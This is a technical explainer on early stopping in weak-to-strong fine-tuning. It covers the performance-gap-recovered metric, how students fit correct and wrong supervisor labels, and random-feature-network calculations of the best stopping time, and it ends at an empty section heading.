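# Early stopping against the copying of supervisor errors in weak-to-strong fine-tuning

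## Weak-to-strong fine-tuning and the purpose of stopping early

Weak-to-strong fine-tuning trains a capable AI model, the student, on labels from a less capable one, the supervisor. The student has already been through pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter phase in which the student learns to reproduce the labels attached to examples of one particular task. Some of the supervisor's labels are wrong, but the student usually still ends up more accurate than the supervisor. In many runs, however, the student is most accurate partway through training and then loses some of its advantage over the supervisor, because it begins to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes along with the correct answers. Early stopping means ending training near that best point, or going back to a copy of the student saved there.

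### The training procedure

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set out the procedure that later work follows. They were at OpenAI and used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Most of their tasks were yes-or-no questions made from public language benchmarks, for example whether a proposed answer to a science question is right. The work runs in this order:

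1. Split the dataset in half, keeping items that share a question on the same side.
2. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on the first half with the correct labels. This model is the supervisor.
3. Have the supervisor label the second half. Its answers are the weak labels. Since it never trained on these items, it makes the mistakes here that it would make on any new item.
4. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on the second half with the weak labels alone.
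5. Test the student on separate items against correct labels. The result is its true accuracy.
6. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels and test that too. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

A weak label can be hard (yes or no) or soft (a probability, such as 0.7). Burns and colleagues used soft labels on the language tasks. If the supervisor gives an item probability q and the student gives it p, training reduces the cross-entropy, −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p equals q. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would therefore minimize the training objective, and a student can beat its supervisor only by falling short of that minimum.

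EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. It used four sets of items: one to train the supervisor, one to train the student, one to decide when to stop training the student, and one to test the student against correct labels. The supervisor labels the second and third sets, so neither the student's training nor the stopping rule relies on correct labels.

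### Why anyone trains a model this way

Researchers study weak-to-strong fine-tuning because they expect people to have trouble supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Developers now steer models largely through human ratings, which works while the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably judge whether the code is safe or follows the user's instructions, so the reviewer's labels would be weak. Nobody can yet run that experiment with a superhuman student, so researchers use a small model in place of the human and a larger one in place of the superhuman system. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the same reason for studying the problem, and adds that models already generate vast amounts of code.

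Burns and colleagues propose that the student can do better than its labels because pretraining has already given it good internal representations of the task. The supervisor then only has to draw out an existing ability, which takes far less than teaching it from nothing. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this on hundreds of intermediate checkpoints from two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Students from early in pretraining failed to outperform their supervisors, and the ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining went on. In their mathematical model, the student improves at first and then levels off at a height that depends on the supervisor's bias. Since its performance doesn't fall afterward, this pattern alone is not an argument for stopping early.

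Burns and colleagues warn that the copying of errors may be a smaller problem in their experiments than it will be when humans supervise future models. Those models will have read enormous amounts of human writing and may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including mistakes. The students in the experiments had no comparable training in predicting what small language models would say.

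### Performance gap recovered

Accuracy alone does not show how much of the student's ability the weak labels brought out. Burns and colleagues introduced a ratio for this, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's true accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

A student that performs as well as its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. PGR can fall below 0 if the student does worse than its supervisor or, occasionally, exceed 1 if it does better than the ceiling.

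Suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of test items and the ceiling is 80%. The student peaks at 70% partway through training, which is a PGR of 10/20, or 0.50. By the end it falls to 67%, a PGR of 7/20, or 0.35. If training had stopped at the peak, PGR would have been 0.15 higher. Multiplying that difference by the 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling gives the difference in accuracy, which is 3 points.

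If the ceiling stays at 80% but the supervisor is right on 78%, the gap between them shrinks to 2 points, and each point of student accuracy raises PGR by 50 points. The method can then look much better when the student has gained only one correct answer in a hundred.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy and PGR on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for a method that filters and relabels the training data. With Llama 3 models, accuracy rose from 75.20% to 81.50% and PGR from 7.19% to 120.50%. With Deepseek models, accuracy rose from 62.39% to 72.94% and PGR from 51.39% to 90.04%. The Deepseek student gained more accuracy (10.6 points against 6.3) but only about a third as much PGR, because the gap between supervisor and ceiling was larger. Calculated from these figures, the gap was about 27 points for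 Deepseek and about 5.6 for Llama 3.

A small gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling also magnifies noise. The GSM8K test has 1,319 problems, so an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of roughly 1.1 points. With a gap of 5.6 points, that is about 20 points of PGR, before counting any uncertainty in the supervisor's score or the ceiling. Shi and colleagues' gain is far larger than that, but many gains from early stopping are not. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which applies the same kind of ratio to a different floor and ceiling, warns that PGR can become arbitrarily large when the two are close, and averages the underlying scores before taking the ratio. EleutherAI left out four datasets on which supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the Anthropic work, Wen, Qiu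 and colleagues chose their two models partly because the gap between them was substantial.

When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, but only about a tenth on predicting which of two chatbot replies a human rater had preferred. Most of the standard methods that Wen and colleagues tuned by hand recovered about a fifth of the gap.

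### Steps, epochs and ordinary early stopping

At each step of fine-tuning, the student makes predictions for a small batch of items, and the training program adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce the mismatch between those predictions and the labels. An epoch is one pass through all the training items. In the chess experiments of Burns and colleagues, the student trained on 50,000 puzzles in batches of 32, so an epoch took about 1,560 steps and the full run of five epochs took about 7,800. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at a given step. Saving many checkpoints lets an experimenter choose afterwards which version of the student to keep.

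Early stopping is much older than weak-to-strong training. In its ordinary form, the experimenter holds some labelled items out of training and periodically tests the model on them. Error on the training items keeps falling as training continues, but error on the held-out items often falls for a while and then rises. The experimenter keeps the checkpoint from around the point where the held-out error starts to rise.

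The textbook explanation for the turn is that the model has begun to fit quirks of its training items, including wrong labels. This generally takes several passes over the data, because a quirk specific to one item can be learned only from that item. The held-out items don't share those quirks, so performance on them reveals the problem.

### Memorized errors and learned errors

A student in weak-to-strong training can memorize too, but it can also learn the supervisor's systematic errors, which ordinary early stopping was not designed to catch. Systematic errors are wrong labels that follow a pattern visible in the input. For example, a supervisor that judges answers to science questions might tend to accept any answer that repeats words from the question. The student can learn this pattern from a few hundred different items without seeing any of them twice, and will then accept the same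 kind of bad answer on new questions. A random error, such as a label that is wrong because someone pressed the wrong key, can't be predicted from the input. The student can only memorize such errors item by item, which does not help it with other questions.

Burns and colleagues observed what looks like the first kind of failure when they trained students for a single epoch to predict raters' preferences. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then started to drop well before the epoch ended. The student had not yet seen any training item twice, so repeated exposure to wrong labels cannot explain the drop. The drop was modest, with the best checkpoint typically about 5 points of PGR above the last. But held-out items labelled by the supervisor are a poor way to detect it, because a student that has learned the supervisor's habits will agree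 with those labels more often.

Suppose random errors flip each correct yes-or-no label with probability η, regardless of the item. A student whose true error rate is r will then disagree with the labels at a rate of η + (1 − 2η)r. As long as η is below one half, this rate rises with r, so the student that agrees best with the noisy labels is also the most accurate. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes this as noise that preserves the expected ordering of hypotheses. For example, if 40% of labels are flipped, a flawless student disagrees with 40% of the labels, and a student that is wrong on 30% of items disagrees with 46%. If the same 40% of labels are wrong in a systematic way instead, the order can reverse, because the flawless student still disagrees with 40% of the labels while an exact copy of the supervisor disagrees with none.

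Burns and colleagues compared predictable and random supervisor errors on a set of science questions. The supervisor and student were both linear classifiers built on a language model's internal features. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could in principle reproduce every one of the supervisor's decisions. It did little better than the supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random flips, which the student could not predict, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels.

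That last condition depends on the student as much as on the supervisor. A trained supervisor is a fixed function of its input, so strictly speaking all its mistakes follow some pattern in the input, but the student may not be able to represent that pattern. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that a linear student trained with squared error inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of the paper's examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both of two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Whether an error counts as systematic or random therefore depends on the particular student, and real weak labels will usually contain some of each.

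With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the student would match the supervisor on every input, and its PGR would be zero. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) find that in a simplified network they can solve on paper, a student that trains forever on the whole population of inputs ends with the supervisor's error. Burns and colleagues came close to this in practice by adding a sentence with the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, which made copying trivial. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002.

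Real fine-tuning stops well short of that limit because the data are finite and the runs are short. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) notes that early stopping becomes essential in some theoretical models because the student in those models trains on the entire population. In the paper's own setting, where the sample is finite, a student can surpass its supervisor without stopping early. Even when a student does start to copy its supervisor's errors, stopping early can help only if the student learns what the supervisor gets right sooner than what it gets wrong.

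## Why correct labels are usually fitted before wrong ones

Students tend to fit correct labels first because correct labels reinforce one another. In gradient descent, each item in a batch pushes the student's weights towards its own label, and the weights move by the sum of the pushes. Correctly labelled items share the features that make their labels correct, so their pushes add up. An item with a randomly wrong label either pushes against the others on a shared feature, where it is usually in the minority, or changes weights that matter only for that item. However, most of the evidence for this account comes from experiments with random errors, and a systematic error can be as easy to learn as a correct rule.

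### The gradient argument in numbers

Suppose a training set has 100 yes-or-no items, 70 with correct labels and 30 with wrong ones. The student sees one feature, which always points to the correct answer, and has one weight to learn. Its margin m is the log-odds it gives to the correct answer, which here is the same on every item, and the corresponding probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). Under cross-entropy, which for yes-or-no labels also goes by the name of logistic loss, an item pulls on the weight in proportion to how far the student still is from its label. That distance is 1 − p for a correct label and p for a wrong one, so

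net pull = 70(1 − p) − 30p

| Margin | Probability of the correct answer | Pull of 70 correct items | Pull of 30 wrong items | Net pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | +35 | −15 | +20 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | +21 | −21 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | +8 | −26 | −18 |

The student starts at a margin of 0, where every item has a weight of 0.5 in the gradient, so the 70 correctly labelled items outweigh the 30 wrongly labelled ones and the margin grows. As it grows, the weight of each correct item falls, because the student already gives its label a higher probability, and the weight of each wrong item rises. At a margin of 2 the weights are 0.12 and 0.88, so the wrong items outweigh the correct ones. Training settles at a margin of 0.85, where the two totals are equal and the student gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7.

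At this balance, the student still favours the correct answer on all 100 items, including the 30 with wrong labels, so its true accuracy is 100% even though it agrees with only 70% of the labels. The wrong labels have only made it less confident. Its accuracy can fall only if it learns another feature that distinguishes the wrongly labelled items.

If the supervisor's errors are random, a feature that lets the student reproduce one has to be specific to that item. Suppose each item has a private feature, such as a name that appears nowhere else in the data, with the same strength as the shared feature. At the start, the weight on a private feature receives a pull of 0.5 from its single item, while the shared weight receives a pull of 20. If a constant pull of 1 moves a weight by 1 in one unit of time, the shared weight comes close to its balance point after about 0.13 units. The student starts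 to reproduce the wrong labels after about 1.5 units, more than ten times as long.

Even at that point, the student's accuracy on new items has not fallen. Each new item has its own private feature, but training has put no weight on it, so the student relies on the shared feature and answers correctly. Memorized errors lower true accuracy only to the extent that the features used to memorize them also appear in other items.

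The student copies the supervisor's errors much sooner when they are systematic. Suppose the 30 wrongly labelled items share a second feature that the other 70 lack, such as a proposed answer that repeats words from the question. The weight on that feature receives a pull of 15 from the first step, compared with 20 on the correct feature. The student still gets these items right at first, but only for about 0.03 units of time, a fiftieth of what it took with private features. It then also gets new items of this kind wrong, and if they are as common as in the training set, its true accuracy drops from 100% to 70%. The feature would take longer to learn if it also appeared on correctly labelled items that pull the other way.

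### Experiments and proofs with random errors

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) documented that image classifiers usually fit correct labels before wrong ones. Earlier work had shown that deep networks can fit entirely random labels, which raised the question of whether they also memorize real data. The researchers put random labels on 20% to 80% of the training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as it fitted the random labels.

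They also estimated how complicated the network's decisions were by counting the held-out images for which an imperceptible change would alter the predicted class. That count rose greatly as the network went from fitting the real pattern to fitting the noise. In another test, they trained 100 networks for one epoch from different starting points. On real data, all the networks classified many images correctly and others incorrectly, as expected if they learn the same common patterns first. On random data, examples differed much less in how often the networks got them right.

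*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports when simple fully connected networks fitted correct and wrong labels. At epoch 5, the networks predicted the original correct label for 96% of the corrupted items when 20% of all labels were corrupt, and for 83% when 80% were. Random errors scatter over several classes, so the correct label can remain the most common one even when most labels are wrong. The networks started to memorize wrong labels at about epoch 10 to 12 and were halfway through by about epoch 18 to 23. Test accuracy had already peaked between epochs 3 and 6, so waiting for clear signs of memorization would have meant stopping somewhat late.

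Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, proved that a linear classifier also fits correct labels before wrong ones, so this order does not depend on anything specific to deep networks. Their data form two clouds of points centred on v and −v, and each label has a probability Δ of being replaced by a coin toss. The ratio of features to items lies between 1 − Δ/2 and 1, and the clouds have little spread along any one feature.

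At first, all items contribute about equally to the gradient. Since most labels are correct, the gradient points along v, and the classifier improves even on the wrongly labelled items. The contributions of the correctly labelled items then shrink while those of the wrongly labelled ones grow, as in the example above. The gradient turns towards directions at right angles to v, which serve as the private features. With so many features, there are enough of these directions for the classifier to eventually memorize every wrong label.

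Liu and colleagues then built a training method on this analysis. It adds the term λ log(1 − ⟨p, t⟩) to the loss, averaged over items, where p is the network's current prediction for an item, t is a running average of its earlier predictions, and ⟨p, t⟩ measures their agreement. The term keeps correctly labeled items contributing to the gradient after the network has learned them, and offsets the gradient from wrongly labeled ones. When the researchers randomized 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the method raised test accuracy from 81.88% to 89.15%. When they instead corrupted 40% of the labels in a way that depended on the image's class, accuracy rose from 80.11% to 90.12%. The gain was smaller, from 69.10% to 72.87%, on Clothing1M, a set of a million photographs from shopping sites with labels derived from the surrounding text, about 38.5% of them wrong. The datasets and networks differ too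 much for a direct comparison, but the method depends on early predictions being right, and errors from real text may make those predictions less reliable.

A theorem by Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, covers a simple neural network. Its assumptions are specific:

- The inputs fall into K tight clusters, and all items in a cluster have the same correct label.
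- The labels are numbers between −1 and 1, at least δ apart, and at most a fraction δ/8 of the labels in each cluster are wrong.
- The network has one hidden layer, which must be wide enough for the number of clusters. Gradient descent trains only the weights leading into that layer, and it minimizes squared error.

Under these conditions, after a number of steps at most proportional to K, the network very probably predicts the correct label for every input near a cluster centre, including the training items with wrong labels. With two classes at −1 and 1, δ is 2 and the theorem allows errors on a quarter of each cluster, but with ten evenly spaced classes the limit falls below 3%.

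The proof splits the mismatch between predictions and labels into what the network has yet to learn about the correct labels and the corruption. The first part lies along directions in which the network's outputs change easily, so gradient descent removes it in a few steps. The corruption lies mostly along directions in which the outputs barely respond, so it takes much longer to fit. Li and colleagues also show that for two inputs a distance ε apart to get outputs that differ by δ, the weights must move at least roughly δ/ε from where they started. Fitting a wrong label surrounded by correctly labelled neighbours therefore requires the weights to move far, and early stopping ends training before they do. In their MNIST experiment, half of the labels were corrupt, yet the early-stopped network still agreed with the original labels on nearly all of its training images.

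### Pretrained language models

Those classifiers mostly started from random weights, whereas a student in weak-to-strong fine-tuning is already pretrained. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) shuffled up to half of the labels in a set of news texts, then fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, on them to mark names of people, places and organizations. BERT learned the task quickly, and its accuracy then stayed flat for several epochs before it began to memorize the noise. With 30% noise, performance on the plateau was only 0.9% lower than without noise.

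The plateau makes the exact stopping point less important, and Tänzer and colleagues conclude that training for a fixed number of epochs can be enough. They attribute the plateau mostly to pretraining, because the same architecture with random starting weights did not have one. During the plateau, sorting items into two groups by training loss alone identified the mislabeled ones with an F1 score (which penalizes both misses and false alarms) above 90%.

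The number of weights that fine-tuning changes may also matter. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which methods that train only a small set of weights, such as LoRA, generally resisted label noise of 20% to 60% better than full fine-tuning. The paper also relays the explanation that these methods have less capacity to memorize, which corresponds to fewer private directions in the worked example.

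Memorizing wrong labels does not always harm performance on new inputs. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models from scratch on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of them with wrong sums. By step 4,000, the main model gave the correct sum for nearly all the mislabeled items. After step 5,000 it began to memorize the wrong sums, and it eventually reproduced almost all of them while still answering new additions almost perfectly. For a memorized item, its second layer often still held the first digit of the correct sum, and later layers replaced it with the wrong digit. This is close to what the worked example predicts for private features. However, Du and colleagues deliberately kept the noise low, and they expect generalization to collapse at higher rates.

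### When the wrong labels follow a pattern

Burns and colleagues call their supervisors' errors instance-dependent, meaning that the chance of an error varies with the item, and consider them much harder to deal with than uniform noise. The theorem on clustered data shows one reason, because it assumes a limit on the errors within each cluster. A supervisor that is right on 90% of all items can still exceed that limit by getting one kind of item almost entirely wrong. Few similar items then have correct labels, so the network can fit the errors while its weights stay close to their initial values.

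The most direct test is *NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024). They collected six sets of labels for the same 5,885 news sentences, again for marking names. The errors came from experts, crowd workers, automatic matching against a database, hand-written rules and GPT-3.5. Noise ranged from 5.5% for the experts to 45.6% for GPT-3.5. For each set, they also simulated a version with the same rates of confusion between classes but with the errors placed at random. They then fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, for 100 epochs on each real and simulated set.

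Early in training on labels with simulated errors, the model matched the correct labels better than the ones it was given. When the errors were real, it matched the given labels better from the beginning, so it was learning the errors alongside the correct labels. The same happened with a smaller model and with one that had not been pretrained.

The researchers also measured the gain from perfect timing by using correct test labels to choose the best epoch. This raised the average F1 score by only 0.63 points, from 77.18 to 77.81, while training only on the sentences whose labels were all correct raised it to 85.99. The ordinary run lasted only ten epochs, a length the researchers had chosen using noisy held-out labels, so the comparison leaves out the damage that a much longer run would have done.

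GPT-3.5 was far larger than the model trained on its labels, so it was not a weak supervisor as weak-to-strong research uses the term. Many of its errors were ordinary nouns marked as names, which is partly a difference in what counts as a name. A small model that does poorly on a task will make other kinds of mistakes, some of them perhaps closer to random for the student. The results also show that a student can outperform its labels without a clean early phase. GPT-3.5's labels had an F1 score of 54.4 on the training sentences, and the model trained on them scored 62.6 on the test sentences.

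Another experiment by Tänzer and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often a mistake must recur before a student can copy it. They removed most examples of one category of name from the training data. BERT needed about 25 sentences containing that category to predict it at all, and about 100 to predict it reasonably well. If a category of error behaves like a category of name, a supervisor that makes the same kind of mistake on 1% of 10,000 items gives the student 100 examples, which is enough to learn it.

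Systematic errors do not rule out early progress, though. In the model of Yao and colleagues, the student starts near the truth thanks to pretraining and trains on a stream of new items, so random noise averages out and only the supervisor's bias remains. If d is the distance between the student's weights and the true ones, the average pull towards the truth is at least

μd − φ

where μ depends on the task and φ is a limit on how strongly the bias can pull. While d is larger than φ/μ, the student must on average get closer to the truth, whichever way the bias points. Below that distance the guarantee disappears. A student that pretraining has already brought very close to the right answer could therefore get worse from the first steps, which would leave early stopping with nothing to gain over not fine-tuning at all.

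### Wrong labels first, and accuracy that recovers

Networks can fit wrong labels before correct ones even when the errors are random. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks learning arithmetic fitted the wrong labels faster in the first epochs, and that the difference was greater when wrong labels were rarer. A three-layer network on MNIST showed a similar order. Each training step in these experiments used the whole training set, and the proposed explanation is that a wrongly labelled item can then produce a stronger signal than a correctly labelled one. Fine-tuning normally uses small batches, so the result may not carry over. The addition models of Du and colleagues learned the correct sums first, so arithmetic alone does not cause the reversal.

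In grokking, a network fits its training items almost perfectly while its test accuracy is still near chance, and starts to generalize only much later. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) studied this by separating a network's final layer, which turns internal features into answers, from the layers that build the features. In their grokking runs, the final layer adapted to the training items before the features were good enough to generalize. This is less likely to happen in a pretrained student, which already has useful features for many tasks. But on a task that pretraining barely covered, early stopping could end training before the student has learned anything that generalizes.

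The error on held-out items can also fall, rise and fall again as training continues, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) credits the first report for deep networks to Nakkiran and colleagues in 2019, and shows the effect in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. Within 4,000 epochs, the error fell a second time only in networks large enough to fit the training set.

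Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, varied the share of random labels on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 10% and repeated each setting ten times. For a standard-sized network, the results were:

| Random labels | Error on held-out images | Best time to stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | Falls throughout | At the end |
| 2.5% to 5% | Falls, rises, then falls below its first minimum | At the end |
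| 10% | Falls, rises, then falls but stays above its first minimum | At the first minimum |

In the middle range, an experimenter who stopped as soon as the error rose would have kept the worse model. Stephenson and Lee explain the pattern with a linear model in which the noise affects only features that the network learns quickly, while slower features are informative and clean. Error rises as the network fits the noise in the fast features and falls again as it learns the slow ones. When they tested this by reducing the images to their 100 strongest components, which removed the fine detail, the double descent disappeared, but accuracy also fell. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) similarly explains the error curve as the sum of two U-shaped curves that reach their lowest points at different times. Chou and colleagues attribute the example they examined to an unusual training recipe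 that degraded the network's features, so some reported cases may be poor evidence about ordinary training.

Double descent shows that accuracy can recover after it falls, but it is a weak reason to keep training a student on a supervisor's labels. Weak supervisors are often wrong on far more than 10% of items, and at 10% the first minimum in error was already better than the second. The recoveries occurred in image classifiers trained from scratch for very many epochs, while fine-tuning often lasts between one and five. A recovery also requires the labels to contain correct information that the student is slow to learn. Where the supervisor is consistently wrong about a kind of item, its labels contain no such information, and longer training only makes the student copy the error more closely.

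## Calculating the best stopping time in a solvable model

Researchers usually have to measure how quickly a student learns the correct part of its supervisor's labels and how quickly it learns the errors. In a simplified model called a random feature network, they can calculate both speeds and, from them, the student's error throughout training. The best time to stop is after the student has learned the target but before it learns the components on which the supervisor makes most of its errors. For some targets, however, no stopping time helps much.

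### Random feature networks

A random feature network has two layers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by its own set of random weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function σ, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. These random weights never change. Training adjusts only the output weights, which combine the units into a prediction:

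prediction(x) = (1/√n) × [w₁σ(u₁·x) + … + wₙσ(uₙ·x)]

Here u₁ to uₙ are the random weights, w₁ to wₙ are the output weights, and n is the number of units, or width. A wider network can combine more features and represent more functions, so width is the measure of strength.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) models weak-to-strong training with a narrow supervisor and a much wider student. Neither is pretrained, so any advantage the student has comes from its size. The labels are numbers, and the error is the average squared difference from the correct answer, scaled so that always outputting 0 gives an error of 1.

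The supervisor trains on correct labels over the whole distribution of inputs, instead of a finite sample, until it can improve no further. Its only remaining errors come from having too few units. The student starts with all its output weights at zero and trains on the supervisor's answers, also over the whole distribution. It therefore can't memorize the labels of individual items, and every error it picks up is systematic.

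### How much the student has copied at a given time

The calculation uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so training time t is continuous. It also treats the student as infinitely wide.

When training corrects the student's prediction on one input, its predictions on similar inputs move too, because they share features. The kernel K(x, x′) measures this similarity. It is the average of σ(u·x)σ(u·x′) over all possible random weights u. The student's prediction on x then changes at the rate

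average over x′ of K(x, x′) × [supervisor(x′) − student(x′)]

Every kernel of this kind has a set of basic patterns, its eigenfunctions, that the averaging rescales without changing their shape. The functions these networks learn are weighted sums of such patterns, much as a musical chord is a sum of pure tones. Each pattern is a component, and the factor by which the averaging rescales it is the rate at which the student learns it. If the supervisor's function contains an amount b of some component and the student's contains a, then

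da/dt = rate × (b − a), starting from a = 0

and the solution is

a(t) = b × (1 − e^(−rate × t))

At time t, the student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−rate × t) of each component of the supervisor's function. The fraction is 63% when t equals 1/rate and 95% when t is three times as long. The formula does not depend on the correct answer. As t grows, every fraction approaches 1 and the student approaches an exact copy of its supervisor, errors included.

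How fast the network learns each component depends on its architecture and the input distribution, not on whether the supervisor gets that component right. Early stopping therefore relies on the network learning the correct components faster than the incorrect ones.

### An example with two components

Suppose the target consists of a single component of size 1, which the student learns at rate 1. The supervisor reproduces it perfectly but adds a false component of size 0.5, which the student learns at rate 0.1. The supervisor's error is 0.5², or 0.25. The student's error is

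e^(−2t) + 0.25(1 − e^(−0.1t))²

The first term is the part of the target that the student has not yet learned, and the second is the part of the false component that it has copied.

| Time | Target not yet learned | False component copied | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 1 | 0.1353 | 0.0023 | 0.1376 |
| 2.7 | 0.0045 | 0.0140 | 0.0185 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.0272 | 0.0275 |
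| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.0999 | 0.0999 |
| 30 | 0.0000 | 0.2257 | 0.2257 |

The student's error is lowest at about t = 2.7, when it has learned 93% of the true component and only 24% of the false one. The error is then 0.0185, less than a thirteenth of the supervisor's. The stopping time doesn't need to be exact, because the error stays below twice its minimum from about t = 1.7 to t = 4.9. The student's error falls below the supervisor's at about t = 0.7 and stays below it, but by t = 10 it is back up to 0.10, and it keeps rising towards 0.25.

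An experimenter could not detect this from the supervisor's labels. The squared difference between student and supervisor is e^(−2t) + 0.25e^(−0.2t), which falls throughout training, from 0.150 at t = 2.7 to 0.034 at t = 10. It would be the same on new items, because the student trains on the whole distribution, so an experimenter who waited for the error on held-out weak labels to rise would never stop training.

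The outcome depends heavily on the two rates. If they are swapped, so that the student learns the false component at rate 1 and the true one at rate 0.1, no stopping time brings its error below the supervisor's. If both rates are 1, the student has always learned the same fraction of each component, so stopping early only scales down the supervisor's whole function. The best fraction is 0.8, which gives an error of 0.20. If the supervisor had already scaled its output by 0.8, the student could not improve on it.

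Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a similar limit for ridge regression, which restrains a linear model by penalizing large weights instead of by stopping early. Their inputs vary equally in every direction, so no part of the target is inherently learned faster than another. The student can then beat its supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty was below the best value. But a student whose penalty varied across directions in a way that suited the task could beat even a supervisor with the best uniform penalty. Unequal learning rates can have the same effect in early stopping, provided they favour the target.

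### Where the supervisor's errors lie

The false component in the example was slow by assumption, but in random feature networks there is a reason for it to be slow. A supervisor with n units can represent roughly the n fastest components well, and much of its error lies near the edge of that range. If the target is made of faster components, the student has time to learn the target before it learns the errors.

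Medvedev and colleagues proved that early stopping lets the student exploit this difference. In their ReLU networks, the student's error is at most of the order of the supervisor's error to the power 1.49, and in their linear networks the exponent is 2. Ignoring constants, a supervisor with an error of 0.01 could then produce a student with an error of about 0.001 in the ReLU networks and 0.0001 in the linear networks.

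Oliveira and Paquette calculated the errors more precisely, at every stopping time. They define a threshold ν that about n components' rates exceed. Averaged over the supervisor's random first layer, the supervisor reproduces a fraction rate/(rate + ν) of each component of the target. It captures 90% of a component whose rate is 9ν, half of one whose rate is ν, and 10% of one whose rate is ν/9.

The student's error then has two parts:

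- The bias is the error of the average student, taken over all the supervisors it might have had. It falls during training as the student learns the target.
- The variance measures how much students of different supervisors differ from one another. It rises during training, because each student copies errors that come from its own supervisor's random features.

In the two-component example, the unlearned target corresponds to the bias and the copied false component to the variance. The two terms add up to 1 at the start and to the supervisor's error at the end. Oliveira and Paquette place the best stopping time where bias and variance are equal, which is a good approximation. In the example, they are equal at about t = 2.3, where the error is 0.021, slightly above the minimum of 0.0185. Because the bias only falls and the variance only rises, the error at the point where they are equal is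 at most twice the minimum.

### A limit on how much the student can improve

In the formulas of Oliveira and Paquette, the student's error is never below the square of the supervisor's error, at any stopping time. The supervisor reproduces a fraction rate/(rate + ν) of each component, so it falls short by ν/(rate + ν). The supervisor's error, E, is the average of these shortfalls, weighted by each component's share of the target's squared size. The average student can at most catch up with the average supervisor, so its squared error is at least the average of the squared shortfalls. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, which here is E².

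This argument assumes that the supervisor has trained to its optimum. The supervisor in the two-component example had not, so its student could reach an error of 0.0185, below 0.25² = 0.0625. If that supervisor can produce only multiples of its function, the best multiple is 0.8. It then gives 0.8 of the true component and 0.4 of the false one, and its error falls from 0.25 to 0.20. The student can never learn more than 0.8 of the true component, so its error cannot go below 0.2² = 0.04. With the same rates as before, its lowest error is about 0.063, at around t = 3.9.

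Medvedev and colleagues proved a slightly looser limit, three-quarters of E², for a much broader class of models. It covers supervisors and students with any features, including pretrained ones, and many training rules besides gradient flow. If the supervisor's error is 0.1, the student's could in principle be as low as 0.0075, but if the supervisor is barely better than guessing, with an error of 0.9, the student's error must be at least 0.61.

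This limit does not apply as strictly to accuracy in yes-or-no tasks. A student whose outputs are all a tenth of the correct size has a squared error of 0.81, but every output has the right sign and so counts as correct. The limit also assumes that the student starts from zero, whereas a pretrained language model may answer many questions correctly before it sees any of the supervisor's labels.

### How wide the window is

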